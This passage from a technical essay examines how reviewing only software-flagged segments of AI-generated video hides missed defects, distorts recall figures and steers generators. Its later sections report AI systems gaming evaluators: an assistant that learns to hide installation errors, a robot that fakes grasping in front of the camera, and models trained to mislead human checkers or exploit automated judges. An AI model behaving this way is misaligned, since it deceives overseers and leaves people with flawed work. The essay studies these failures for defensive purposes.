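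The largest of these studies is still strong evidence for reading only selected images. AI-assisted readers, working from images the software selected, missed only four of 3,276 patients with a listed lesion, while full reading missed 833. The pooled list includes every lesion that full reading found, even if the software left it out, so the software must have left out very few of those. It could also have left out any number of lesions that full reading missed, because those would not be on the list.

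A list of lesions from experts outside the comparison, as in the 2020 study and the double-headed study, can include lesions that the tested readers missed both times, but experts miss things too. Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues name deep enteroscopy, in which a doctor passes a scope far into the small bowel, as the only independent check, but doctors cannot ethically or practically do this to every patient.

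### Selection as an aid and as a replacement

There is good evidence that software helps as an aid. Experienced readers found more lesions in less time with SEE-AI's boxes, and the 2020 and double-headed studies found gains even when readers saw only selected frames. Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues also argue that filtering out normal images lets readers concentrate on the most ambiguous lesions, and that this should reassure doctors about missed disease.

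That reassurance does not extend to every tool. TOP100 also selects frames, but it lost almost a quarter of the diagnoses that full reading produced, while the model in the double-headed study helped readers make more. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight comparisons in which software cut reading time by 50% to 92%. An early version of one rapid-reading mode had a recall 11 percentage points below the expert consensus, while a later version roughly matched full reading. None of the eight studies measured whether patients got treatment sooner or bled less.

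The case for replacing full review with selected frames is therefore weak, except where one positive finding is enough to act on. A doctor who sees active bleeding in the selected frames can arrange treatment without reading the rest. Likewise, a video team can reject an ad after seeing one badly wrong scene. But the team can't label a whole video clean just because the selection has no visible defects, and if it needs a complete list of defects for training, it also has to look outside the selection.

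Generated video is a harder case than capsule endoscopy for two reasons. First, polyps do not become more common because TOP100 misses them, so a hospital can measure the miss rate and expect it to hold for similar patients. A generator trained on reviewers' labels can change in response to what those labels leave out. Second, doctors know in advance what kinds of lesion to look for. Devanand and colleagues sorted findings into ten predefined categories, and SEE-AI was trained on labelled images of known diseases. A new generator may produce a kind of defect that nobody has named, and neither the flagging model's training data nor the reviewers' instructions would cover it.

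## How missed errors disappear from the labels, and how random checks recover them

Researchers could count the lesions that TOP100 missed because another doctor had read the full recordings. A team that reviews only flagged segments has no full viewing to compare with, and its dataset marks unwatched footage as clean. Any figure calculated from that dataset overstates the flagging model's recall. Checking a random sample of unflagged segments can correct the figure, but a small sample leaves the corrected figure very uncertain.

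### From "not watched" to "no defect"

In the running example, reviewers record 720 defects among 20,000 segments. If the dataset has only two labels, defective and clean, the other 19,280 segments count as clean, whether or not anyone watched them.

| What happened to the segment | Segments | Real defects among them | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer confirmed the flag | 720 | 720 | Defective |
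| A reviewer rejected the flag | 1,980 | 80 | Clean |
| Nobody watched it | 17,300 | 200 | Clean |

The recorded defect rate is 3.6%, but the true rate is 5%. The flagging model's measured recall is 100%, because it flagged all 720 recorded defects, but its true recall is 80%. Any model would score 100% on this measure, since reviewers can record defects only in segments the model flags.

A worse flagging model can make the generator look better to a manager who watches only the apparent defect rate. If the model's recall fell from 0.8 to 0.4, reviewers would record 360 defects and the apparent rate would drop to 1.8%.

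The dataset's precision figure is fairly accurate (27%, against a true 30%) because reviewers check every flag. But good precision can make people overconfident about recall. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a case about a train accident. They kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of what they retrieved was relevant.

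### Retraining the flagging model

Label errors matter more once the team trains on the labels. In the version of the example with vanishing objects and impossible falls, the reviewed dataset lists 684 of the 800 vanishing objects but only 36 of the 200 falls, so the other 164 falls are labelled as clean footage.

Suppose the team retrains the flagging model on all of these labels. If the new model can't distinguish the 36 labelled falls from the other 164, the best estimate it can learn for any such fall is 36 in 200, or 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag none of them, and recall for falls would drop from 20% to zero. If it can distinguish the two groups, it will learn to repeat the old model's choices, and recall for falls will stay near 20%. A real model might do better than this, for example because it learned something about gravity from other data, but these labels would make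 falls harder to learn.

Testing on the same labels would hide the problem. Model B, from the earlier comparison, catches 80% of both kinds of defect, so its true recall equals the old model's. If its misses are independent of the old model's, it flags 576 of the 720 recorded defects, so its apparent recall is 80%, compared with 100% for the old model. It also flags 224 of the 280 defects labelled clean, which the test counts as false alarms. A team that trusted the test would reject model B, although it finds four times as many impossible falls as the old model.

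The team could leave unwatched segments out of the training data so that the new model doesn't learn to treat them as clean, but its examples would still come only from footage that the old model selected. Legal document review software has the same weakness when it retrains continuously and queues the highest-scoring documents first. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn that such a system can miss relevant documents that it consistently scores low, and they recommend regularly sampling from lower in the ranking. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which makes this kind of software, so they have little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

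### Verification bias

Medical researchers found the same problem with diagnostic tests. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test result is above a certain level, so they rarely learn whether men below that level have cancer. Accuracy figures based only on the men who had biopsies make the blood test look better at finding cancer than it is, an error statisticians call verification bias.

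Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. The closest parallel to flags-only review comes from policing. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, two of the three studies gave toxicology tests only to people who had already failed the police evaluation.

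Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It uses the share of disease among the patients whom doctors checked to estimate the share among those they did not, separately for positive and negative test results. In terms of video review:

recall = F·q / (F·q + N·e)

F is the number of flagged segments, and q is the share of checked flagged segments that are defective. N is the number of unflagged segments, and e is the elusion rate, here the share of checked unflagged segments that are defective.

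Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, then, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. Correcting for the missing biopsies gives an estimated 67 cases among all the abnormal scans and 50 among all the normal ones, which lowers the estimated recall to 57%.

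The formula can't be applied to flags-only review, because nobody has checked an unflagged segment and e is therefore zero divided by zero. With the 720 recorded defects, an elusion rate of zero would mean a recall of 100%, a rate of 1% would mean 81%, and a rate of 5% would mean 45%. The labels are equally consistent with all of these rates, and no statistical method can determine which is correct unless some unflagged footage is checked.

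A few checks may not help much either. When Cronin and Vickers change the number of diseased patients found among the 40 biopsied normal scans from two to one, the corrected recall rises from 77% to 87%, and with none it is 100%. They find the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected recall of 100% because nobody with a negative result turned out to have the disease. One missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. Recall was much more stable in a heart study with 32 missed cases, where adding or removing seven or eight would have moved it by only about three points.

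The correction also assumes that the checked cases are typical of the unchecked ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that estimates go wrong when doctors decide whom to check partly by using other information about the patients. Free playback has this flaw because reviewers choose which unflagged footage to watch. If they play 500 unflagged segments that looked odd in the thumbnails and find 20 defects, scaling up would give an estimate of 692 missed defects, when the true number is 200. If they skim the dullest parts instead, the estimate would be too low.

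Doctors sometimes discover a missed diagnosis because the patient later falls ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether any sign of a clot appeared later. A missed defect in a video clip produces no such sign, so a video team has to look for it.

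### The elusion test

Lawyers already use random checks to look for relevant documents that a model missed. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents covered by the other side's requests, and there can be millions to search. A model ranks the documents, lawyers read the ones near the top, and the rest go into a discard pile that they presume is irrelevant. In an elusion test, the team reads a random sample from the pile to estimate its elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are in fact relevant.

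The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a more thorough check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Any party that used a model had to draw 500 documents that its review had identified as relevant, 500 that reviewers had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read, then mix all 3,000 for a lawyer who knew the case to review. The lawyer could not know which group a document came from or what anyone had decided about it.

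These piles correspond to the rows of the table above. If a video team drew the same numbers of segments and its checker never made a mistake, the checker would find about 500 defects among the confirmed flags, 20 among the rejected flags and 23 in the unwatched footage. Multiplying each share by the size of its pile gives:

- confirmed flags: 720 × 500/500 = 720
- rejected flags: 1,980 × 20/500 ≈ 79
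- unwatched footage: 17,300 × 23/2,000 ≈ 199

The model and reviewers together therefore found 720 of about 998 defects, or 72%. Sampling the rejected flags matters because it catches defects that reviewers watched and dismissed, which a plain elusion test would leave out.

The court treated a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but did not judge the review on recall alone. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or repeated what they already had. If a substantial number of important documents remained, the review had to continue and the party might have to repeat the check. The same judgement makes sense for video, where one impossible fall in the unwatched footage may be more informative than another 20 vanishing cups.

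The order is based on the assumption that the collection is complete, so its sample misses any documents that a keyword search removed before the model ranked the rest. Grossman and Cormack recommend drawing another 1,600 documents from those excluded. Grossman was also the special master who signed the Illinois order, so the recommendation is not independent of it. A video team should likewise sample any footage that software skipped before anyone saw a timeline, because the check would otherwise not cover it.

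A low elusion rate can also accompany low recall, so the 1.2% in the running example doesn't mean that the model catches 98.8% of defects. Ahmadia and colleagues call this inference a common mistake and give an example in which the elusion rate is 5% but recall is only 55%. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant, where a review that finds none of them has an elusion rate of 1%.

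### Keeping the checker blind

A checker who knows that a segment wasn't flagged has reason to expect nothing in it. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare such checkers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from his questioners. They argue that when checkers can guess how someone previously classified a document, nobody can put a limit on the error in the resulting estimate.

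If every segment in a session comes from the unflagged pile, the checker will soon work that out, even with the flags hidden. Mixing in flagged segments prevents this and also makes defects less rare. A set of 300 unflagged segments would contain three or four defects. Adding 300 flagged ones raises the total to about 92 in 600, or 15%, which should reduce the tendency to overlook defects because they are rare.

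Ahmadia and colleagues suggest following the blind check with a second pass, in which the checker sees the original classification wherever it differs from their own and may change their mind. They want every change logged. In unflagged video, this second pass is biased toward fewer defects. The two classifications differ only where the checker found a defect, so the second pass can remove reported defects but can't add any that both the model and the checker missed.

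Some second look is necessary, though, because false marks greatly inflate the estimate of missed defects when defects are rare. Suppose the checker wrongly marks 1% of clean segments. A sample of 300 unflagged segments would then produce about three false finds and two real ones, raising the estimate from 200 missed defects to about 490. The reviewers at Anoki disagreed often enough to make this error rate plausible. It is better to have another person confirm each find, also without knowing whether the segment was flagged. With so few finds, this takes only minutes.

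### What 300 checks can show

Suppose a blind checker watches 300 of the 17,300 unflagged segments, which takes 20 minutes, and finds two defects. Checkers miss things too, so the estimate has to allow for the share they recognise, u:

missed defects ≈ N·k / (n·u) = 17,300 × 2 / (300 × 0.6) ≈ 190

Here N is the number of unflagged segments, n the number checked and k the number of finds. The value of 0.6 for u is an assumption, but it is in line with evidence from legal review, where Grossman and Cormack cite an average recall for human reviewers of 59% in one study and 50% in another.

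The estimate is close to the true count of 200, partly by luck. The 95% interval runs from roughly 20 to 690 missed defects. If the team treats the 800 flagged defects as known, the model's recall could be anywhere from 54% to 97%, so they can't tell whether the model is poor or excellent.

The check could also find no defects. The chance of that in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the rate of defects the checker would notice. It falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a team that finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,600 clean checks, the rule gives a limit of 0.19%. Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%, probably because they used a two-sided interval.

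After 300 clean checks, the rate of noticeable defects is probably below 1%. In 17,300 segments, there could still be up to 173 noticeable defects, or about 290 after accounting for u. In the running example, 300 checks would find nothing about 12% of the time, even though the footage contains 200 defects. A team that took a clean result as proof of clean footage would repeat the original mistake.

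Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The intervals below assume an average number of finds.

| Segments checked | Playing time | Finds | Missed defects, 95% interval | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 minutes | 2 | 20 to 690 | 54% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 hours | 7 | 80 to 410 | 66% to 91% |
| 3,000 | 3.3 hours | 21 | 125 to 310 | 72% to 86% |

Three thousand checks take slightly longer than watching all the flagged segments, so a reasonably precise figure for recall would double the team's viewing time. That is a lot of extra work for a 22-hour batch. But precision depends mainly on how many missed errors the checks find, not on the size of the batch, so the same 3,000 checks would add only about a tenth to the viewing time for a batch ten times as large.

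Legal teams have often misjudged these sizes. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points. Two percentage points of 17,300 segments is 346, more than all the missed defects in the example. The real margin is narrower when the rate is near 1%, but the usual two-point figure doesn't reflect that. Another popular size, 385, comes from a margin of five points. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that to estimate recall that closely, the sample has to contain 385 relevant documents. In the video example, where 5% of segments are defective, a team would need to check about 7,700 segments to find 385 defective ones.

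Ahmadia and colleagues also give an example with nearly the same elusion rate as the 300 checks but five times the sample. Ten of 1,500 discarded documents are relevant, and the estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even that interval treats the total number of relevant documents as known. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines the more common case, in which samples from both the retrieved and unretrieved documents add error.

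The 300 random checks correct the team's figures but only two of its labels, leaving 198 defects in the dataset labeled as clean footage. The two finds can still suggest what kind of defect is being missed. Impossible falls make up 160 of the 200 missed defects, so if checkers notice both kinds of defect equally well, there is a 64% chance that both finds are falls. That result would be a good reason to search for more falls.

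### Checking high-scoring segments more often

A team can find more defects with the same number of checks by concentrating on unflagged segments with higher suspicion scores. In the earlier threshold table, the 5,850 unflagged segments that score between 0.3 and 0.5 contain 150 defects, while the other 11,450, which score below 0.3, contain 50.

The defects found are then no longer typical of the unflagged footage, so each one is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a segment had a one in 39 chance of entering the sample, a defect in it counts as 39. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by u. Li and Kanoulas (2020) use a more elaborate version in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* to decide when a document review can end. They change the chances of selection as the review goes on and still get an unbiased estimate of the number of relevant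 documents left.

The table shows three ways to divide 300 checks in the example. The standard error is the typical distance between the corrected estimate and the true value of 200.

| Checks on scores of 0.3 to 0.5 | Checks on scores below 0.3 | Average finds | Average estimate without the correction | Standard error with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (plain random sample) | 199 | 2.1 | 200 | 139 |
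| 150 | 150 | 2.7 | 260 | 127 |
| 240 | 60 | 3.8 | 370 | 148 |

Splitting the checks evenly between higher-scoring and lower-scoring segments finds more defects and gives a slightly better estimate than a plain random sample. Putting four fifths of the checks on the higher scores finds still more defects but gives a worse estimate, because the estimate then depends heavily on 60 lower-scoring segments. Usually none of those 60 contains a visible defect, but when one does, it counts as 318. Without this weighting, the team would overestimate the missed defects by 85% on average.

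Weighting by score relies on the same model whose mistakes the check is meant to find. If the model gives impossible falls the same scores as clean footage, many of them will be in the low-scoring group, which the team checks least. If the team stops checking that group, its segments have a zero chance of selection, and no weight can bring their defects back into the estimate. A plain random sample is probably safer for a first check of a new flagging model, especially since the gain from weighting in this example is small.

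### Measuring recognition with planted errors

The estimate of 190 missed defects depends heavily on u. The two finds imply about 290 missed defects if checkers recognise only 40% of unflagged defects, and about 140 if they recognise 80%. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same checkers would still miss the same kinds of defects.

A team can measure u by planting errors. An editor takes clean segments, makes a cup vanish or a ball fall upwards, and mixes the results into the checker's session. If the checker notices 30 of 50, u is about 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.74. That uncertainty alone would move the estimate of missed defects between about 155 and 255, which is small compared with the uncertainty from a sample of 300. The team has to keep a list of the planted segments so it can remove them before anyone trains on the data.

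The weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they think of. Suppose checkers recognise 80% of vanishing objects but only 50% of impossible falls, and the missed defects are mostly falls, so checkers would recognise 56% of them overall. If the editor plants only vanishing objects, the team will measure 80% and estimate 140 missed defects instead of 200. Crude editing also inflates the measured rate, because a visible splice is easier to spot than a generator's own mistake. *EduPanel* has a similar limit, because its false scores include only errors that a person could verify from the video.

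Real defects from earlier checks make more realistic test material, but they include only defects that somebody noticed. A second blind checker provides another estimate, based on how many of the defects one checker finds are also found by the other. This estimate fails when both overlook the same defects, just as two readings of a capsule recording can both miss a lesion and leave it off the pooled list. Each of these methods is therefore more likely to overstate u than to understate it, so the team should treat the resulting number of missed defects as a minimum.

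### Defects that no single segment shows

For example, a character might have a scar on the left cheek in the first scene and on the right cheek in the ninth. Each four-second segment looks normal on its own. A checker who sees random segments in random order can't recognise this defect, so its u is zero, and even a check of all 17,300 segments would give a count of zero for such defects.

Playing half a minute before each sampled segment would help a checker catch a cup that disappears behind a box, but not the scar. Catching the scar requires watching whole videos, so the same viewing time covers a much smaller sample. If the 20,000 segments come from ten-minute videos, there are about 133 videos, and the 20 minutes that covered 300 segments cover only two videos. If a fifth of the videos contain a contradiction between scenes, there is about a 64% chance that neither of two randomly chosen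 videos has one. By the rule of three, a team would have to watch 30 videos, or five hours of footage, without finding a contradiction to conclude that fewer than 10% of videos contain one, assuming the checker never misses any.

Whole videos make poor samples for ordinary defects, because one bad video can contain a dozen similar mistakes that reveal little about other videos. A team that cares about both ordinary defects and contradictions between scenes therefore needs two samples, one of scattered segments and one of complete videos. It should also count the two kinds of error separately, since a contradiction between scenes doesn't belong to any single segment.

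## How a generator comes to make the errors reviewers miss

In the running example, flags-only review leaves 280 defects in the dataset labeled "clean". Those labels have already distorted the team's statistics and its flagging model. If the team also trains its generator on them, training will discourage the defects that reviewers record but do little to discourage the ones they miss.

### From a label to a change in the generator

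The simplest way to use the labels is filtering, in which the team deletes every segment that reviewers marked as defective and trains the generator on the rest. In the version of the example with two kinds of defect, deleting the 720 recorded segments reduces vanishing objects from 4% of the footage to 0.6%, but reduces impossible falls only from 1% to 0.85%. Impossible falls therefore rise from 20% of all defects to 59%.

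Preference pairs can do more harm. The generator makes two clips from the same prompt, a reviewer picks the better one, and training makes clips like it more likely. Suppose one clip has a vanishing object and the other has an equally bad fall. The reviewer prefers the clip with fewer recorded defects. At the earlier rates, reviewers record the vanishing object 85.5% of the time and the fall 18% of the time. The clip with the fall then wins 70% of these comparisons, the clip with the vanishing object wins 3%, and the rest are ties. Training on such pairs makes bad falls more likely relative to vanishing objects.

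Many teams use the labels to train a reward model, which can score any number of videos. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. Any gap in the labels also carries over to everything the reward model scores. In the example, a reward model that had learned the average label would deduct 0.855 points for a vanishing object and 0.18 for a fall. A change that prevented one vanishing object but caused four falls would raise the expected score by 0.135 points.

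In reinforcement learning, the generator makes videos, a reward model or other judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring videos become more likely. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of videos from one prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that in a group of four clips, two are clean, one shows a vanishing cup that review would catch, and one shows an impossible fall that review would miss. If a clip scores 1 when it appears clean to reviewers and 0 otherwise, the cup clip gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. Training then pushes the generator toward the impossible fall as strongly as toward each clean clip.

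None of these methods requires the generator to intend to deceive, or even to have any information about reviewers and flags. Under filtering, it never receives a score. Selection is enough to produce these errors, because unrecorded defects survive into the next version more often than recorded ones.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean training that raises a stand-in score at the expense of the real goal. The paper attributes this partly to compression, in which an evaluator gives very different outputs the same score. Flags-only review compresses this way because it labels both a flawless clip and a clip with an unflagged fall as clean.

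### Five rounds of training

Repeated training can change the mix of defects. Suppose the team generates a new batch of 20,000 segments after each round of training, and each round reduces each kind of defect by half the share that is detected. Vanishing objects then become 42.75% less common per round (half of 85.5%), and impossible falls become 9% less common (half of 18%). These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that training removes exactly half of the detected share.

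| Training rounds | Vanishing objects | Impossible falls | Recorded defects | Share of defects missed | Falls if some vanishing objects turn into falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 720 | 28% | 200 |
| 1 | 458 | 182 | 424 | 34% | 250 |
| 2 | 262 | 166 | 254 | 41% | 267 |
| 3 | 150 | 151 | 155 | 48% | 265 |
| 4 | 86 | 137 | 98 | 56% | 254 |
| 5 | 49 | 125 | 65 | 63% | 239 |

After five rounds, recorded defects have fallen by 91% and real ones by 83%, from 1,000 to 174, so the record only slightly overstates the generator's improvement. But reviewers miss most of the defects that remain. The flagging model's recall has dropped from 0.8 to 0.41, although the model is unchanged, because the generator has mostly stopped making the defects that the model detects well. A recall figure measured before training would therefore be far too high.

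In this basic version, impossible falls become less common, but more slowly than vanishing objects. They can increase if fixing one defect creates another. For example, a generator that used to make a cup vanish when it slid off a table might, after training, keep the cup visible but let it drift down too slowly. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the vanishing objects removed in each round are replaced by impossible falls. Impossible falls then peak at 267 and end at 239, up from 200 at the start. Recorded defects end at 85, which the team could hardly distinguish from the 65 in the basic version.

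Defects can also decline together. If both kinds came from one weakness, such as inaccurate modeling of how objects move, training against vanishing objects might reduce falls at the same rate and leave only 12. The number of remaining falls therefore ranges from 12 to 239 depending on how the defects are related, and flags-only labels contain very little information about that relationship.

### A theory of feedback from partial observation

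In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when people give feedback on behaviour they can only partly observe. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and a software package called CUDA, and a person judges the work from a log file. The assistant can install CUDA with a setting that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. When the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training on this feedback produces an assistant that hides errors.

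In the general theory, s stands for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and G(s) is the attempt's true return, the total reward it deserves. The person receives only an observation, O(s), and forms a belief about what could have led to it. The observed return is the average over that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the person gives to s′ after seeing O(s). When comparing two attempts, the person is more likely to choose the one with the higher observed return, and this likelihood increases with the gap between the returns. Standard training methods assume that people saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, these methods recover G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G, and then train toward the wrong target.

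For any attempt, the person's mistake is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures by comparing a policy, the rule that determines what the system does, with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimate and average observed return are both higher than the best policy's. Despite the name, this definition does not involve intent. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimate and true return are both lower than the best policy's, so it gives up real value to make a better impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

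Their main theorem is that if training on partial observations leads to a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't optimal by the observed measure, then the trained policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof is short. Let J be a policy's average true return, J_obs its average observed return, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ its average errors. Then:

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is called overjustification.

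The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the person's choices follow the pattern described above. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute expected returns like this, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their experiments used small simulated tasks and a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

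### Applying the theory to flagged video

For flagged video, s is the whole clip and O(s) consists of the flagged segments and the blank stretches between them. Let the true return be minus the number of defects. A clip with two defects, a flagged vanishing cup and an unflagged fall, has a true return of −2. If a reviewer confirms the flag and the dataset counts unwatched footage as clean, the clip's observed return is −1. If training made such clips more common because they outscore clips with two flagged defects, that would be deceptive inflation.

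General suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If a reviewer assumes that clips hide half a defect on average and takes half a point off each one, every comparison comes out the same as before. The reviewer would have to deduct more from the clips that do hide a defect, but a timeline with no flags doesn't show which ones those are.

False flags could cause overjustification. Suppose the flagging model often marks fast but physically correct motion, and reviewers accept some of those flags. They will underrate good action scenes, so a generator scores higher by making slower videos that trigger no flags. Reviewers then underrate fewer videos, but the videos are duller, which is a loss if viewers wanted action.

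The theory fits flagged video only loosely. Lang and colleagues assume that what people observe depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the system's actions. In flagged video, reviewers judge the generator's output, which also determines where the flags go, so a slight change in the pixels can hide a segment from them. Treating the finished video as the state solves this formally, but only if the flagging model and its threshold never change, and a real team will probably change both. They also assume that the same events always produce the same observation, which fails under free playback because reviewers play different parts of the same clip.

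The theorem also doesn't apply to a flawless generator if blank stretches count as clean and there are no false flags, because flawless videos then get the best possible score on both measures. It applies when the generator can't avoid every defect and has to trade one kind against another. But a generator whose defects all went unflagged would score as well as a flawless one, so training on the labels wouldn't favor the flawless one.

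In the theory, the observed and true averages are equal if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. A video team can't know its generator that well, but random checks of unflagged footage would help the team understand it better.

### When people are the evaluators

The oldest example of partial observation in this field comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about research by Christiano and colleagues. It describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

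The fix gave the evaluators better information without changing the learning method. The evaluators had lacked depth cues, but they watched the clip, so they could in principle have become suspicious. The failure would be worse under flags-only review, because reviewers can't notice a problem in a segment they never play.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at spotting its errors. Their programming experiment is the closest published parallel to flags-only review. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed a problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. Ten students with programming experience then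 had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct.

After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong judgements rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that people usually check for and wrote less readable code. In a separate experiment with questions about long texts, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

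These results would be strong evidence for the selection argument, but they may not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the finding may come from major bugs, which made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study therefore shows how one could test for the effect, but it is weak evidence of its size in practice.

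### Video generators trained against automated judges

The video studies found so far all use automated scores during training, and none uses labels from people who worked with flags. They can show that a video generator exploits the weaknesses of whatever scores it, but they don't measure how strongly labels from reviewers who check only flagged segments would affect it.

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to make videos of an agent finding its way through a maze. After initial training on example videos, the generator's path matched the best solution in 33.3% of regular mazes. The team then tried two kinds of reward. One came from a multimodal language model that judged whether the video solved the maze, and the other from software that tracked the agent and compared its path with the known solution.

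Exact matches rose to 61.1% when the tracked path was the reward, but fell to 11.1% when the language model was the judge. The generator had learned to show an agent moving smoothly and confidently along a wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. It also gave a perfect score to a clip with visible glitches and reported that there were none. Such a judge has the same faults as a flagging model, so a team that used one for both jobs would train its generator to make videos that the model doesn't flag and reviewers never see.

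A generator could earn a high path score from the tracked reward by removing walls from the maze in later frames, so Liu and colleagues added a term that penalises changes to the maze. The term worked on most maze types, but in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the measure of how well the layout stays intact still fell from 94.1% to 73.0% during reinforcement learning. The gains were also uneven, with exact matches on irregular mazes falling from 56.9% to 47.9%.

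In *Wan-R1*, the score missed errors. Scores can also penalise motion, as Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE* when they trained a generator against a fixed reward model. It scored the video while it was still a noisy, compressed draft, which takes less computation than producing the finished frames. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but a separate measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The score for keeping the main subject consistent rose, which is unsurprising because a subject that hardly moves has fewer chances to change shape.

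Halfway through this run, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones (0.753 against 0.554). Su and colleagues explain that the generator was by then producing videos unlike those the reward model had been trained on, so the scores were no longer very meaningful. The decline may vary in speed between runs. After 500 steps with a fixed reward, the motion score is 54 in one of the paper's tables and 67 in another, perhaps because the two figures come from different runs.

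Other work reports the same loss of motion. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), fine-tuning a video editor against a reward cut motion by 61% but improved the match between the video and the text instruction. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that current rewards tend to favour sharp, stable and cautious videos, and that most score the video as a whole, which makes them insensitive to brief failures. A reward model trained on one verdict per video could therefore overlook a half-second glitch even if reviewers had caught it.

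*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that, when rewarded directly for motion, earn a higher motion score with flicker or a shaking camera. In other cases, rewarding a closer match to the text prompt reduced motion. Both happen because the generator is trained on a sum of several scores, so it can raise one at the expense of another.

Li and colleagues also found that the scores within a group become more alike during training, leaving GRPO little to compare. The same would happen in the running example. If each group consists of eight four-second clips, about 25% of groups contain a recorded defect before training, but only about 2.6% do after five rounds. In every other group, all the clips get the same score, so the group provides no training signal, although 174 real defects remain in the batch. The team might conclude from this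 that the generator is finished.

### Keeping the generator close to where it started

*SHIFT* (2026), a paper about improving motion in generated video, lists several of the many ways researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking, including penalties that keep the generator close to an earlier version and reward models that change during training. For flags-only labels, the important question is whether a remedy adds information about the defects reviewers missed.

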